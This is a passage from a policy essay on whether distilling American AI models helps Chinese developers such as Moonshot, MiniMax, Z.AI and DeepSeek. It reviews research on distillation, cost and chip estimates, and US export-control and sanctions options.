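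Silently altering answers can also undermine a prosecution for computer fraud. After the *Eddings* decision, a prosecutor needs to show that the owner of a computer took some step to withdraw permission. A provider that recognises a distiller and keeps serving it poorer answers has arguably left its permission in place. The provider would do better to bar the company in writing first, and use altered answers only on accounts that appear afterwards.

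## How much capability distillation transfers

All four arguments for treating distillation as a security threat assume that Chinese models would be noticeably worse without American ones to learn from. Since outsiders can't test this on the Chinese flagships themselves, the best evidence comes from smaller experiments, most of which compare a student model before and after distillation. The gain they report is usually larger than the counterfactual uplift, since a developer that lost access to Claude wouldn't leave its model untrained. It would find another teacher model, pay people to write examples, or do more reinforcement learning. For a given student, the uplift is

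$$U = S_{\text{American teacher}} - S_{\text{best alternative}}$$

where each $S$ is the student's final score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student scores 40 before training, 70 after training on Claude's answers, and 66 after training on answers from an open-weight Chinese model. Distillation has added 30 points, but access to Claude has added only 4.

### Style without knowledge

In early 2023 several research groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea more strictly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. Crowd workers compared the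 models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

The students did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Student | Before training | After general conversations | After questions like the test's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

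One way to read these scores is as the share of the gap between student and teacher that training closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Training on general conversations widened the gap between the students and ChatGPT. The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, including its frequent use of lists, and the crowd workers often missed the errors in their answers. But training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the test closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. Distillation could transfer a narrow skill that the training data covered well, but it did not copy all of ChatGPT's abilities together.

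Gudibande and colleagues found that starting with a larger model helped more than adding ChatGPT data. They concluded that a company with a big lead had little to fear from imitation, but that a developer with an equally good model could easily copy its behaviour. The second conclusion is the relevant one today because Chinese developers now build strong models of their own. The experiment is also dated because it trained student models only on finished answers, without reasoning. The researchers noted that reinforcement learning or cleverer data collection might do better.

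### Learning from reasoning traces

Distillation became much more effective once student models could train on reasoning traces. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 along with several small models it had trained on R1's traces and answers. A 7-billion-parameter one solved about half the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) without any reinforcement learning of its own.

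Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, set out to discover which parts of the method matter. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, each of which changed one step and left the rest alone. In a typical experiment they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They then used the best choice at every step to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, more than doubled the original model's average score:

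| Test | Qwen model before training | DeepSeek's 7B student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

The researchers had kept the first two tests aside while designing the recipe, so they had not simply tuned the student to pass them.

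A distiller can get far more capability from the same teacher by choosing better questions. When Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer the same number of questions from different sources, the student averaged 38.8 with the best set of programming questions and 21.6 with the worst one they listed. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was a good way to get more data. Filtering out bad answers made no significant difference.

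These results show that distillation can transfer a lot of reasoning ability to a small model that starts out poor at it. They are weaker evidence about a Chinese flagship that already reasons well. They also suggest that American models add little to what a developer could get elsewhere, because both teachers were Chinese models that anyone can download, although an American model, GPT-4o mini, wrote some of the questions. If R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models, some American ability reached the students indirectly, but a developer using R1 today wouldn't need an American account to get it.

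### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

In *OpenThoughts*, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the tests that the student was preparing for. One possible explanation is that a stronger model may skip steps that the student needs to see. Models differ in how they write out their reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which compares 11 teachers and five students, describes OpenAI's gpt-oss traces as concise and DeepSeek-R1's as generally more detailed. QwQ's text may also have been easier for the student to imitate because both models come from Alibaba's Qwen line.

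Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, has run into this problem himself. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, he and Brand discuss why nobody seems able to improve the best public training set by replacing its teacher, QwQ, an old model by then, with a much stronger one, though many researchers have tried. Lambert suspects that they would also have to redo an earlier stage of the student's training, but he doesn't know. He isn't sure that fine-tuning an Olmo model on Claude's full reasoning traces, if he could get them, would make it any smarter.

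Ai2 trained Olmo partly on answers from several teacher models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of distillation. But Ai2 published Olmo's training data, so other researchers could measure one teacher's effect by removing its answers and retraining the model. None of the accused Chinese companies has made this possible for its flagship model.

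If training on an older open model's outputs works as well as training on Claude's, then blocking access to Claude does little to hold back a Chinese developer. But the evidence that it works as well comes from public research, and a company with more staff and computing power may have learned to use stronger models as teachers. Lambert thinks Chinese developers have probably made progress on this, and says he would love them to explain how.

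### Distilling several teachers at once

The most impressive results of 2026 come from a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer starts with one model and makes several copies. It trains each copy in a different subject by reinforcement learning, which produces a specialist in mathematics, another in programming, and so on. It then trains a student to combine what the specialists have learned. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. It writes a solution, and the specialist in that subject gives its own probabilities for what should have come next at every token. Training reduces the difference:

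$$L = \sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's own text, and $q$ and $p$ are the student's and the specialist's probabilities for each possible token $v$. The loss is zero when the two distributions match, and rises steeply when the student gives high probability to a token that the specialist gives low probability. Unlike ordinary distillation, which trains the student on a teacher model's text, this method gives the student feedback on every token of its own text.

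*MOPD* (2026) describes using distillation to combine specialist models into one Qwen student with 30 billion parameters. This closed 91 to 95% of the gap between the student and the specialist in every subject. The next-best way of combining the specialists scored 5.5 points lower on a normalised scale. Xiaomi used the same method for the model in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and that model matched or beat its strongest teacher in most areas. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model with 250 billion parameters, and cites earlier methods of this kind from DeepSeek and Nvidia.

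These figures are not evidence of what Moonshot gets from Claude, because the method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and Anthropic doesn't sell those. The teachers in *MOPD* also had to share the student's origin for training to remain stable. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports worse results when the teacher was a poor match for the student. The method works very well for combining abilities that a developer has already created through reinforcement learning, so a Chinese company can now distill heavily without taking anything from an American one.

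### Lambert's account of modern training

Lambert has given the most detailed public estimate of what the accused companies gained. In his February 2026 Interconnects article on Chinese models, he assumed that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would then total between 150 and 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. The set of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had about 20 billion, so he considered this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model, though he did not think it was crucial to these companies' abilities.

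His total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Long programming sessions can easily reach 25,000 tokens, but at an average of 1,000, the same exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set. The number of useful tokens could be lower still, since some of the traffic may have been ordinary work.

After Kimi K3's release in July, Lambert explained in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* where such data fits into training. Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to solve research-level physics problems, an area where he thinks American models are far ahead. It would write or collect suitable problems, get answers and preferably reasoning traces from an American model, and fine-tune its own model on them. This would teach its model roughly how to approach such problems. The developer would then use the improved model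 to generate more examples, keep the good ones, and finish with a lot of reinforcement learning. Distillation gives the model a start in an unfamiliar skill, but most of the improvement comes from the later stages.

Lambert believes this start can save a developer a few months in a specific area, but he thinks the overall effect of distillation is shrinking. A few years ago, a developer could get close to the frontier just by fine-tuning on a million of the best model's answers. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and it requires the student model to make its own attempts. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and Claude can't generate them for the student.

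Developers could still use Claude to grade their models' attempts, which challenges Lambert's view. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in July that distillation becomes more important as reinforcement learning grows, because Chinese developers can use the strongest American models as judges. Lambert replied that a big training run has tens of millions of attempts, so grading them through an API would be far too slow and expensive.

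Cost is a weaker objection than Lambert suggests. In a hypothetical run with 30 million attempts, grading 50,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million tokens would cost $15 million. A well-funded company might accept that, and access through proxy services may cost less than the list price. Speed is a better objection, because expensive chips would sit idle while Claude graded the student model's attempts. A developer could avoid both problems by having Claude grade a small sample and training its own fast grader to imitate the results. Lambert accepts that DeepSeek may have used Claude for something like this, but doubts that it had much effect.

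Lambert opposes broad restrictions on distillation, so a low estimate suits his position. But he also criticised Thompson, who opposes restrictions too. Lambert believes Chinese developers obtain useful reasoning traces by getting around the limits that American companies place on their models, which is awkward for people who see nothing wrong in what those developers did.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI reach a very different conclusion in their September advisory, which calls distillation the "critical core" of how the accused companies develop models. The two accounts are compatible if "core" means only that distillation is a routine and valuable part of the process. Lambert calls synthetic data (training material written by models) arguably the most useful tool an AI researcher has. The accounts conflict if the agencies mean that most of the resulting ability comes from American models, but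 the agencies have published no measurement showing that. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, gives a reason to doubt it. If training on a strong model's answers were enough, any developer could quickly catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers, and he doesn't expect that to happen.

Lambert's account is more convincing on the available evidence because it explains why distillation helps so much in some experiments and so little in others. The agencies instead infer that distillation matters from the effort put into it. But like the agencies, Lambert has not measured its effect on a Chinese flagship model. Brand says nobody knows how much better a student model becomes when trained on fresh answers from Claude rather than on answers from an open model two generations older, which is almost exactly the uplift in question.

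### DeepSeek's small share

As a rough test, if Claude's answers were driving Chinese progress, the companies that collected the most should have the best models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February. Sokhansanj points out that its models are nevertheless among the most powerful in China, and suggests that it may have distilled no more than Musk says every AI company does. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible and guessed that a small team had collected the data without most of the company knowing.

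The other companies don't fit a simple pattern either. MiniMax collected nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but in July Lambert and Brand ranked Moonshot and Z.AI highest among open-model developers, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. Brand thought MiniMax might join the second group by the end of the year.

This is weak evidence against a large effect, because Anthropic's count is a poor measure of how much each company distilled. It covers only the distillation of Claude that Anthropic detected, whereas the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek could have bought other people's conversations with Claude as well. The companies also differ in talent, computing power and strategy, any of which could hide the effect of distillation on their rank.

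Even a small number of answers can have a large effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were nearly five times as many as Guha and colleagues used in each of their experiments, and that smaller number was enough to change a small model's scores considerably. A large model that already reasons well would normally gain much less from the same data, but a carefully chosen set on one neglected skill could still be useful.

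### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Release dates are a better test, since a model can't be distilled from one that doesn't exist yet. They matter most for Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

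Xian's dates are misleading because 1 July was Fable 5's second launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users on 12 June, when the US government placed it under export controls, and restored access after the government lifted them. Someone could have collected the model's answers before 12 June, more than a month before K3 appeared.

A month is still too short for Moonshot to have used Fable's answers in much of K3's initial training, which would normally take months for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have added some during the final stages, but Lambert puts this kind of fine-tuning at the start of a long process of refinement, most of which would have had to fit into the remaining weeks. He concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 or on Z.AI's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. That seems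 right for any large effect, but a last-minute improvement to one or two skills is possible. The dates also don't rule out access to an unreleased version of Fable, though there is no public evidence of it.

The argument about dates rules out K3 depending on Fable, but not on older Claude models. By February, Anthropic had already attributed millions of exchanges with those older models to Moonshot, which left plenty of time to use them. By September, it had linked the company to more than 23 million, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Kratsios may still be right that Moonshot distilled Fable, if it did so for a different model.

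K3's performance doesn't settle how much capability distillation transfers. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. Brand used K3 for his own programming and found its code simple and readable, but it missed unusual cases that OpenAI's models caught. He put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for that work.

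A model that does better on standard tests than on unusual problems fits Kratsios's description of a distilled copy. It also fits a model whose developer worked hard on popular benchmarks, which Lambert says Chinese companies tend to do. More computing power may also have helped Moonshot catch up quickly. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers had much more of it for this generation of models than for the last, partly through smuggled chips and data centres abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, cites The Information as reporting that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development.

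### The teachers named for DeepSeek

Most of the American models that the agencies list as teachers came out too late to have contributed to the original versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

The timing is consistent with an earlier accusation. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of o1-preview, which it had released in September 2024, about four months before R1. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team had a working student model within two months of o1's announcement, so DeepSeek had enough time. But DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, a version of the model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with a program checking its answers. DeepSeek could therefore produce strong reasoning without training directly on o1's traces. R1-Zero did start from V3, whose web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and these may have given it some useful habits. We can't tell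 from the dates whether R1 would have been any worse without those answers.

### Z.AI's late model

American companies have tightened their defences, which should show what happens when distillation becomes harder. The Business Times reported that one source partly blamed these defences for Z.AI missing its November date for GLM-5.5. Constantin, citing Reuters, adds that a source familiar with Moonshot described a similar slowdown there. Moonshot had started to distill Google's and Meta's models instead, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy and the newest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes.

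If distillation helps, cutting it off should cause delays, and the same problem at two companies is stronger evidence than at one. Both are independent developers, which Kevin Xu of Interconnected expected a cut-off to hurt most. But GLM-5.5 has been delayed only by weeks so far, and the link to the safeguards rests on one anonymous source for each company.

GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that much larger can be delayed by many new problems. Z.AI's staff also have an obvious reason to blame American companies rather than their own planning.

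Moonshot's switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Google's and Meta's as teachers can support either side. Moonshot must find distillation useful, since it immediately looked for replacements. But if the new teachers work nearly as well, it gained little from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in particular, and defences at only those two companies won't achieve much. All four companies are American, so the switch doesn't show that Moonshot could do equally well with Chinese teachers.

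Chips complicate the comparison further. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power. KIberblick puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule came too late to explain much of GLM-5.5's original delay, but it could prolong it. Moonshot, which trains its models on rented computers abroad, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot would have lost both its preferred teacher models and much of its computing power by then, so if K4 were late, it would be unclear which loss had delayed it.

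## Whether distillation undercuts export controls

Supporters of Representative Huizenga's bill on model theft present distillation as a way round chip export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that China evades them "by distilling U.S. closed-source models instead of training its own". But a distiller does train its own model, and needs chips to do it. Using American models' answers may reduce the number of chips it needs, but that is an economic question, separate from whether the answers are themselves exports that legally require a licence. They might not be, even if distillation saved a great many chips.

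### The price of 13 million exchanges

The cost of the 13 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax depends on their length and the price per token. Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is a reasonable start, though the average could be as low as 1,000. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so we assume an average price of $10 per million. Training on the exchanges would take about 180,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) per trillion tokens, at the rate DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives for Nvidia's H800 chips.

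| Assumed tokens per exchange | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Price of the exchanges | $130,000 | $1.3 million | $3.25 million |
| Chip-hours to train a V3-sized student on them once | 2,300 | 23,400 | 58,500 |
| Those chip-hours as a share of V3's final training run | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

If each were 10,000 tokens long, MiniMax's exchanges would cost $1.3 million at the official price, and the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 could train on them in about half a day. MiniMax may have paid less, because proxy services resell access at a fraction of that price, according to SecureWorld.

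Even $3.25 million is less than 0.02 per cent of the more than $18 billion that IAPS estimates OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent on research computing since 2024. But MiniMax didn't get $18 billion worth of research for $3 million, because much of that spending went on other abilities and failed experiments. Buying a product also nearly always costs less than developing it.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

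DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In early 2025 many people took the figure as proof that the chip controls had failed, since a Chinese company seemed to have nearly matched American models for a tiny fraction of the cost. The NSA, CISA and the FBI, as quoted by SecureWorld, later objected that the figure omits the "true cost" of distilled data. This objection can be read in two ways.

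If the agencies mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is trivial. Five billion tokens at $10 per million would cost $50,000, adding less than 1% to the total. If they mean what American companies spent developing the models that generated the data, the omitted cost could be billions of dollars, but developers don't normally count costs that way. For example, nobody adds DeepSeek's research budget to the cost of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

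The figure is a poor guide to the chip controls because it covers only the final training run. It isn't comparable to an American developer's total spending, which includes research. V3 also doesn't show that a developer can manage without American chips, because it was trained on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed that chip to satisfy the first version of the controls, and could sell it in China until late 2023.

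### How many chips the answers replace

Generating text takes little computing. MiniMax could have produced 130 billion tokens with its own model, or an open-weight one, for roughly as many chip-hours as it takes to train on them. But that text could not have demonstrated abilities that the model lacked. The computing that distillation replaces is therefore whatever the developer would have spent to build those abilities another way:

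$$\text{computing saved} = \text{yearly research computing} \times \text{years saved} \times \text{share spent on the skill}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a Chinese developer spends $1 billion a year on research computing, a tenth of it on one skill, and distillation saves three months of work on that skill. The saving is $1 billion × 0.1 × 0.25, or $25 million. That is an excellent return on a $1.3 million outlay, but only 2.5% of the year's computing budget. If distillation saved three months on every skill, it would save $250 million, a quarter of the budget, and would seriously undercut the export controls.

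Lambert estimates that distillation saves a few months in a specific area, which is closer to the first case. That figure is not a measurement, and a developer could distill several skills at once, so the true saving may lie between the two cases. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to other Chinese developers who then distill the improved model.

At $2 an hour, $25 million pays for 12.5 million chip-hours, or about 1,400 chips running for a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased its export policy on chips of similar speed. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 in China. On these invented figures, one licence for 1,400 H200s would give the developer as much computing in a year as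 it saved through distillation. A government that wants to limit China's computing power has to compare the computing it licenses with the computing saved through distillation.

### The chips a distiller still needs

Anthropic argues that distillation does not defeat the controls, because distilling on a large scale itself requires advanced chips. The table suggests that this is wrong for the narrowest step, training the student model on the collected exchanges. A modest cluster would need only a day or two to train a V3-sized student on all of MiniMax's exchanges, even with several passes over the data at 10,000 tokens per exchange.

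Anthropic is right about the rest of the work. The developer first needs a strong model to fine-tune. Training V3 took DeepSeek well over two million chip-hours, and today's larger models take more. The developer also needs chips for reinforcement learning and for serving its customers. Claude's answers reduce the number of chips needed to serve customers only if they help make a smaller model good enough.

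Distilled answers and chips therefore mostly complement each other. A developer needs chips to train a model on Claude's answers, and with plenty of them it can turn a small set of good examples into a large improvement. If the answers make each chip more productive, the developer loses more from every chip it can't buy, which is a reason to keep the controls rather than a sign that they have failed.

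The little evidence from the companies fits this. Z.AI's delay, which one source blamed partly on tighter defences, has so far lasted weeks, whereas Moonshot expects that losing all its rented computing would add at least six months between major releases. Moonshot may be overstating the effect, since it has an interest in keeping its chips.

Distillation also gives a less durable advantage than chips do. Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting distillation, Axios reported. A chip keeps working for years after the sale, but a distiller has to regain access each time it wants to learn from a newer model.

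### Whether an answer is an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. They define "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. The rules do not cover information published without restrictions on sharing it further. Separate arms trade regulations cover technical data about weapons.

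None of these definitions depends on who wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a schematic for a missile guidance system is therefore controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot drew it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain requests. Every model produced information that an expert judged likely to be controlled in at least one weapons category. The institute didn't build anything to check that the information was correct.

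Just Security rejects the possible defence that AI models only repeat what is already public. It argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private answer to one customer is not a publication. Both points are sound, but they do little to bring distillation under export controls. MiniMax, for example, mostly wanted help with programming and using software tools. An answer that repairs an online shop's checkout page isn't necessary to make any controlled item, and 13 million such answers wouldn't be either. An answer containing real missile guidance code could need a licence even if nobody trained a model on it.

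The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as "technology" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they are necessary to develop another item the regulations control. To apply this argument to a distiller, officials would have to show that the rival AI model is a controlled item, and the Commerce Department has removed the control-list entry that came closest to covering such a model.

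### Model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of advanced closed models to the export control list as entry 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the threshold at $10^{26}$ training operations. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$, about one-thirtieth as many.

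The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry would have been little use against distillation anyway, because it covered sending Claude's weights abroad, and a distiller never receives the weights.

### Remote access and the June order

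A customer in another country can use an American computer without anyone shipping it. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software. A company that let foreigners use a program on its American server had not exported the program, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Using Claude through an API fits that description well.

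The Commerce Department took a different position on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. It used its power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order made sense only if letting someone use a model counts as "releasing" it. The essay calls this interpretation strained, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

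Distillation is the best argument the department could make for its reading. If a rival can reproduce the model from enough of its answers, giving access might amount to handing the model over. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code and convert it into object code for a computer to run. A determined engineer can work backwards from the object code, yet the EAR explicitly don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By this comparison, the possibility of slow and imperfect reconstruction isn't enough to make access to a model an export.

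Distillation is a weaker case still, because the distiller trains a different model and doesn't reconstruct Claude at all.

It is unclear whether distillation had anything to do with the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic said the government never raised the issue. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His statement still described access for foreigners as a "deemed export", so the department did not abandon that theory.

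The theory would also place the legal burden, oddly, on the AI company. Just Security argues that the company exports the answers it provides and can face civil penalties even if the user tricked it. If ordinary answers were controlled exports, Anthropic could be liable for each one that Moonshot obtained under a false name. That would give AI companies a strong reason to verify their customers, but those that can't may have to cut off permitted users too. In June, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities.

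Before controlling access to models, the government would also have to decide whether to test for a dangerous ability itself or only for counterfactual uplift, meaning what a model adds to abilities already available elsewhere. Hoefer observes that the first test is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model. The EAR already have a version of the second, since officials can relax a control when foreigners can buy a comparable item from someone else. Controlling ordinary programming answers would be hard to justify on the second test, because open-weight Chinese models are close to the American ones in programming.

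### Tools for punishing or preventing distillation

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | In use against chip diversion; DeepSeek's listing on hold | Supplies to listed companies, including chips |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | In force; first used in February 2026 | Distillation, if it counts as trade secret theft |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Approved by a House committee; not law | Distillation |
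| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | In force since June 2026 | Distillation, through voluntary defences |
| Rule on overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chips only |

The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List if "specific and articulable facts" give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and officials refuse these licences by default. IAPS recommends adding distillers to the list.

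Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's older view of hosted software, an answer from Claude isn't an exported item. Listing a distiller would therefore cut off its supplies without making its access to Claude an export violation. Some of those supplies already require a licence. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters have needed one since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at a site outside the country. A listing would still matter because it would also cover ordinary equipment and software, replace case-by-case review of chip licences with a presumption of refusal, and discourage banks and cloud companies from dealing with the distiller.

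In 2025, an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. As of June 2026, the administration had not acted because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The panel decided before Anthropic published its February figures, and officials' public case against DeepSeek concerned its support for China's military and intelligence services. Blacklisting the company would therefore not by itself set a precedent for punishing distillation.

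Lack of proof doesn't seem to be the obstacle to listing DeepSeek. In November the Commerce Department added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to its Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department didn't say any diversion had occurred. The department acted on risk alone against companies outside China, whereas listing DeepSeek would confront Beijing directly.

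The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act could punish distillers more severely. It requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or economic stability. The president must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions, such as freezing assets. IAPS points out that the Act also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft, which could include proxy services. The government made its first designations under the Act on 24 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's report. Using the Act against a distiller would depend on the doubtful claim that a model's answers, taken together, are a trade secret.

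The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) avoids that difficulty because Huizenga wrote it specifically about extracting abilities from closed American models. After the 180-day assessment, the government would publish a list of the companies responsible. The committee that manages the Entity List would vote on adding them, and the president could block their property under the emergency law behind most American sanctions. According to Just Security, the bill also covers the operators of fraudulent account networks and requires annual updates for three years. Huizenga has tried to attach it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

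The sanctions would be optional. Just Security defends this because a president who can delay or withhold a penalty can use it to bargain with the companies and Beijing. That is true, but the same discretion allowed DeepSeek's listing to go unused after officials approved it. Publishing the list and the assessment would at least make inaction visible and give outsiders more evidence.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June memorandum on AI in the security agencies, carries no penalties. It calls for partnerships only with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. These partnerships could help providers recognise distillers, but the memorandum places no obligation on providers or on anyone in China.

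### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't obtain advanced chips for its own site in Malaysia could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes that gap. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

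The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipping chips. The same reasoning could in principle extend to models, by treating API access as if the provider had shipped the model to the customer. But the rule also deleted the entry for model weights, so there is no longer a general control on shipping models with which to align remote access.

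The rule doesn't restrict distillation, though it could limit what a distiller does next. According to Morrison Foerster, computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which works out to about 15,800 units, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 760 H100s.

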